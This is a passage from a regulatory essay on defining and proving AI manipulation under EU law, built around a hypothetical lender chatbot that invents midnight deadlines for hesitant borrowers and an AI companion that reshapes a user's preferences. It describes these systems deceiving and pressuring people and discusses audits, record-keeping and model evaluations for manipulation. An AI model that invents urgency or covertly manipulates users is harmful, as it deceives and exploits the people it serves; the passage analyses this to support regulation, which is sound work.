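They think ordinary AI credit approval would fall outside the definition, because its users are not predictably unaware of how it influences them. The definition would cover a system that developed its messages through personalisation and repeated *A/B testing*, which means showing different versions to different users and keeping whichever works best. It would therefore cover the lender's sales chatbot but not its approval software. That result is sensible, but the reason for excluding approval software is doubtful, since few applicants know how a credit model works. A better reason is that approval software decides whether to lend and does not try to change what the applicant wants.

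Like the description in the Guidelines, the definition also covers a great deal of ordinary advertising. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that the AI Act does not forbid subliminal techniques as such, only those that distort behaviour harmfully. So their definition relies on the harm condition to keep ordinary persuasion lawful, and a legislature that dropped the condition could not safely keep the definition. (Huawei funded the work, and one of its aims was to avoid excessive burdens on companies. The definition is broader than most companies would probably have liked, though, and its purpose was to guide designers, not to settle what the law requires.)

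It is hard to collect evidence that people were unaware of being influenced. The obvious method is to ask them, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people tend to agree with what a question suggests. Someone asked whether a chatbot influenced them may say yes for that reason alone.

A bigger problem is that a company could make its influence less hidden by adding a notice, such as "This assistant adapts its messages to you." In the bookshop experiment, labels and a warning did little to stop people choosing sponsored books. A rule that covered only hidden influence might therefore let a company keep most of the effect as long as it added a notice.

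Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But Janice knew what her father was doing when he made her feel guilty about her trip. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use guilt trips as an example of manipulation that the victim can see, and treat covertness only as a good proxy for it. That seems the better view for a regulator, who could count concealment as evidence against a company without clearing every company that was open about what it did.

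### Changed preferences and informed decisions

Franklin and colleagues would also extend the ban on distorting people's behaviour to cover distorting their preferences (what they like and dislike). When a system learns someone's preferences and adapts to them, it affects what the person does and, in turn, what they prefer. This change in preferences may not alter their behaviour until much later, when it is hard to trace to the system. This account fits the woman's case better than any rule about a single decision does, because her AI companion taught her to prefer staying in.

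But preferences change all the time, so a regulator would have to estimate how hers would have changed without the companion. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate such "natural shifts" for people who use recommendation feeds. The estimate depends on the comparison, which could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. Which changes count as harmful is also a political question. If people would have become more left-wing or right-wing without the feed, it is not obvious that a regulator should use that shift as the baseline.

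One of their suggestions avoids part of this problem. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later compare the answer with what they did. Suppose the woman had told her companion service that she wanted to spend ten hours a month on it, and a year later she was spending sixty. Her answer would give the regulator a baseline that she had set herself, before the companion had much chance to change it. The increase would not prove manipulation, since people also spend more time reading novels than they planned.

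Franklin and colleagues also define an informed decision, which they say requires:

- full comprehension of the relevant information, possible outcomes and alternatives
- accurate and sufficient information
- the absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques
- an understanding of how far the AI may be influencing the choice.

Requiring full comprehension would set the standard too high, because many people who borrow from honest banks do not fully understand their loans. Defining an informed decision partly by the absence of manipulative techniques would be circular, because Article 5(1)(a) already requires both such a technique and a decision impaired by it. A requirement that the information be accurate is the easiest to enforce, since an investigator can compare what a chatbot told customers with the real terms.

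Their definition of deception fits the lender less well. It covers intentional acts by which an AI system creates a false impression of its own goals, capabilities, operations or effects, but Marek's false impression was about the loan. Franklin and colleagues include systems that misrepresent what they know, so one could argue that the chatbot pretended to know of a deadline, but it is strange to need that argument for a plain lie. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O’Neill and Hoffmann define deception more simply, as distorting the content of someone's decision by supplying false information. They define manipulation as distorting the way the person reasons.

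### Weighing factors case by case

A court could also weigh several factors instead of applying a strict definition. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggests four questions about an influence. Did the person give free and informed consent? Would a reasonable person have been aware of the influence? Did the influencer exploit an imbalance of power? Did the influence cause harm, or was it meant to?

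Shaheed reports that some commentators use harm to distinguish manipulation from permissible influence, while others treat it only as something that makes manipulation worse. The weight given to each factor can also vary. For example, one might require harm before condemning how a parent influences a child, but give more weight to unequal power when software filters what the child sees.

Marek's case is easy under this approach. He did not agree to be put under pressure, a reasonable person would not have known that his hesitation triggered the deadline, the lender knew far more than he did, and he lost his home. Tom would also have a complaint about the chatbot that secretly made him quit smoking, at least if harm is only an aggravating factor. A regulator could then use harm to decide the size of a fine, not whether there had been a breach.

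However, companies would struggle to predict the results. Suppose a charity's chatbot tells donors a true and very sad story, chosen because it worked best in trials. Consent and power support one conclusion, concealment may support the opposite one, and nothing in the report establishes which matters more. A human rights court can develop such a test over many years of judgments, but the test is a weak basis for a fine of up to 7% of turnover.

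### Definitions written for whole models

Two newer definitions concern the risk that a powerful AI model creates across society, rather than whether someone manipulated a particular person. According to the European Commission, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with part of the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "harmful manipulation" as the risk of enabling someone to strategically distort behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The means include persuasion as well as deception and personalised targeting.

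Including persuasion in a ban would be a serious mistake, because it would threaten every effective election campaign. Including it here is more reasonable because the definition only tells developers which risks to assess and reduce. A model that could write honest but extremely persuasive messages for millions of voters might be worth worrying about even if no single message wronged anyone.

The chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to AI systems built on them. Its chairs assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would have these obligations. Marek's lender would not be one of them, and Marek is one borrower, not a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker.

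Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability level that triggers extra precautions. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. If a model reached the level, Google would prepare a detailed safety case and review the remaining risk before releasing the model to outsiders.

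The level is even less suitable for judging an individual case. Google describes it as exploratory and says that its risk assessments often involve some subjective analysis. It also treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses the model to cause harm, but the lender's chatbot may have learned to give false deadlines without anyone wanting it to. When Google decides whether it can release a model, it may also consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. That affects how much risk a release adds, but it would be a poor defence for whoever lied to Marek.

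These frameworks could still produce evidence for a regulator. Google DeepMind (2026) measures efficacy (whether a model changes people's minds) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). The European Commission's code calls for rigorous, reproducible tests that match a model's expected use. If a developer's tests showed that its model often invented urgency when told to sell, and the lender had seen the results, the lender could hardly call the false deadlines unforeseeable.

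### Rules that avoid the state of mind

A regulator can make some rules about manipulation without first settling what it is. Legislators could ban particular techniques, require companies to test their systems, or make them explain suspicious results.

Lists are the most familiar option. Zhong and colleagues draw theirs from psychology and behavioural economics. It contains three subliminal techniques: images that appear too briefly to notice, messages masked by other sights or sounds, and *priming*, which exposes people to ideas that may affect what they do next. It also contains five mental shortcuts or tendencies that an AI might exploit:

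- judging by resemblance to a stereotype
- giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind
- relying too heavily on the first figure one hears
- preferring to leave things as they are
- following the crowd.

Zhong and colleagues say that their list, which is meant to help people recognise manipulation, is not exhaustive. It would make a poor list of banned practices because it would also cover ordinary selling. Honest star ratings encourage people to follow the crowd, and any seller who names a price first gives the buyer a figure to rely on. The list also omits false urgency, so a regulator would have to treat the lender's deadline as deception. The science behind some entries is weak too. In 1957, Vicary reported that messages flashed during films had raised popcorn sales by 57.7%, but other researchers have long disputed the result. A famous finding that people walked more slowly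 after reading words about old age has failed to replicate.

Zhong and colleagues would also replace the word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) with "invokes", so that developers could not defend themselves by saying they never meant to exploit anyone's biases. The Commission already reads the article as not requiring human intention, so the change would now achieve less than they hoped. It would make the text clearer, but regulators would have to rely more on the other conditions to exclude honest star ratings, which also invoke a bias.

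Lists work better when they describe what a company does rather than what happens in the customer's head. The EU's existing blacklist bans false deadlines, for example. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a leaked draft blacklisted ten design traps.

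Companies can work round any list. The lender's chatbot could tell hesitant customers, "I can't promise you this rate tomorrow," which is true of almost any offer and might work nearly as well as the lie. A list therefore needs regular updates, and probably a general rule behind it. Franklin and colleagues reject a list of exploitable psychological traits because it too would soon be out of date.

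Duties to design and test systems carefully are harder to get around, because a company has to repeat the tests when it changes the system. Zhong and colleagues want compulsory audits before launch and monitoring afterwards. The regulator would then have to prove only that the lender had failed to test its chatbot or had ignored the results, not that Marek's decision was impaired. These duties also put the work on the company that built the system. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the Digital Fairness Act for still leaving too much of that work to users.

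Companies under a testing duty may produce tests that find nothing. Carroll and colleagues note that a company invites bad publicity if it shows that its own product manipulates people, and that executives may cut funding for research that threatens profits. They also cite Willis's warning that companies may generate too many personalised messages to monitor them all or recover them later. A testing duty should therefore specify what to compare, such as hesitant and confident customers, and require companies to keep the messages.

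The remaining option is to shift the burden of proof. English judges do something similar in undue influence cases. EU consumer law already lets authorities require a business to back up its factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the business does not. A rule on manipulation could go further and require a business to explain itself when its system puts pressure mainly on people who show doubt or distress, and the pressure leads more of them to accept.

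The trigger has to be narrower than paying special attention to hesitant people, because a good shop assistant who sees a customer hesitate will often say more about the product. The regulator should have to show pressure, such as deadlines, guilt or repeated requests after a refusal. The lender might still have an innocent explanation. For example, hesitant customers may have asked more often than others how long the offer would last, and the chatbot answered them correctly.

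Because the fines are so large, a court might refuse to make a company prove its innocence. A safer rule would shift only the burden of producing evidence to the company and leave the regulator to prove the breach. This would still help the regulator, since the company holds most of the evidence.

| Approach | Can investigators get the evidence? | Does ordinary persuasion stay lawful? | Is the rule hard to evade? | Can companies predict the result? |
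|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to influence people | Yes, from training records | No | Yes | Yes, but it covers most sales software |
| Intent of the system | With difficulty | Not without a further condition | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence | Partly, by testing users | Only with a harm condition | No, a notice may be enough | Partly |
| Distorted preferences | With difficulty | Only if the technique must also be wrongful | Yes | No |
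| UN factors | Usually | Usually | Yes | No |
| List of mental shortcuts | Usually | No | No | Partly |
| List of specific false claims and designs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duty to test and keep records | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the tests are specific |
| Shifted burden of evidence | Yes, the company must supply it | Yes, if the trigger is narrow | Mostly | Depends on the trigger |

No approach meets all four criteria by itself, but the last three complement one another. The list deals quickly with plain lies, the shifted burden deals with new tricks that do the same work, and the duty to keep records makes sure that there is something to examine. Four versions of the lender's sales talk show the difference:

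| What the chatbot tells customers | List of false claims | Hidden influence, on Bermúdez and colleagues' broad definition | Shifted burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer ends at midnight, which is false, if they hesitate | Banned | Covered | Lender must explain |
| It can't promise the same rate tomorrow, if they hesitate | Probably not banned | Covered | Lender must explain |
| The offer ends at midnight, which is true only for those who hesitate | Not banned | Covered | Lender must explain |
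| The offer ends at midnight, which is true for everyone | Not banned | Probably not covered | No explanation needed |

The shifted burden and the broad definition give the same results here, but only the broad definition would cover the many A/B-tested advertisements that put no pressure on anyone.

### What investigators would need from the lender

Investigators first need the conversation logs. These should show when each message was sent, because Marek's pause matters as much as what he typed, and which version of the chatbot he was using. Investigators also need the lender's real offer terms to check whether each deadline was true. A random sample of conversations is better than a file of complaints, since customers who never discovered the lie will not have complained.

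Investigators would want to learn from the training records what the chatbot was rewarded for and over what period, since rewarding a signature within ten minutes is very different from rewarding a loan repaid within a year. They should also ask whether the lender penalised false statements, what instructions it gave the chatbot, and whether the training data included transcripts from salespeople who used fake deadlines. If it did, the chatbot may have copied fake deadlines from the transcripts and learned from the reward only when to use them.

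The lender's internal tests may be the best evidence. A company that improves a sales chatbot will often have compared versions on randomly chosen customers, which is the kind of experiment a regulator would otherwise have to run. If hesitant applicants signed more often when they saw a deadline, the lender had evidence that deadlines changed decisions. Investigators should also look for versions that the lender abandoned. If it tried a chatbot that never mentioned deadlines and dropped it because it sold fewer loans, a regulator can explain why the deadlines stayed without asking what the chatbot intended.

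If the lender kept few records, investigators could pose as customers. Carroll and colleagues call this a sock puppet audit, in which simulated users interact with the real system. Outside researchers who do it often breach a company's terms of use, but a regulator could act under its legal powers. It might run 400 scripted conversations, identical except that half include a two-minute pause after a question about repayments. If the chatbot mentioned a false deadline in 70 of the 200 conversations with a pause and two of the 200 without, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

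Such a test would show what the chatbot does, but not how real borrowers respond, so the regulator would still want the lender's sales figures. The regulator would also have to move quickly or order the lender to preserve the old version. If the lender retrains its chatbot every month, an investigator who starts in June cannot test the version that Marek talked to in March.
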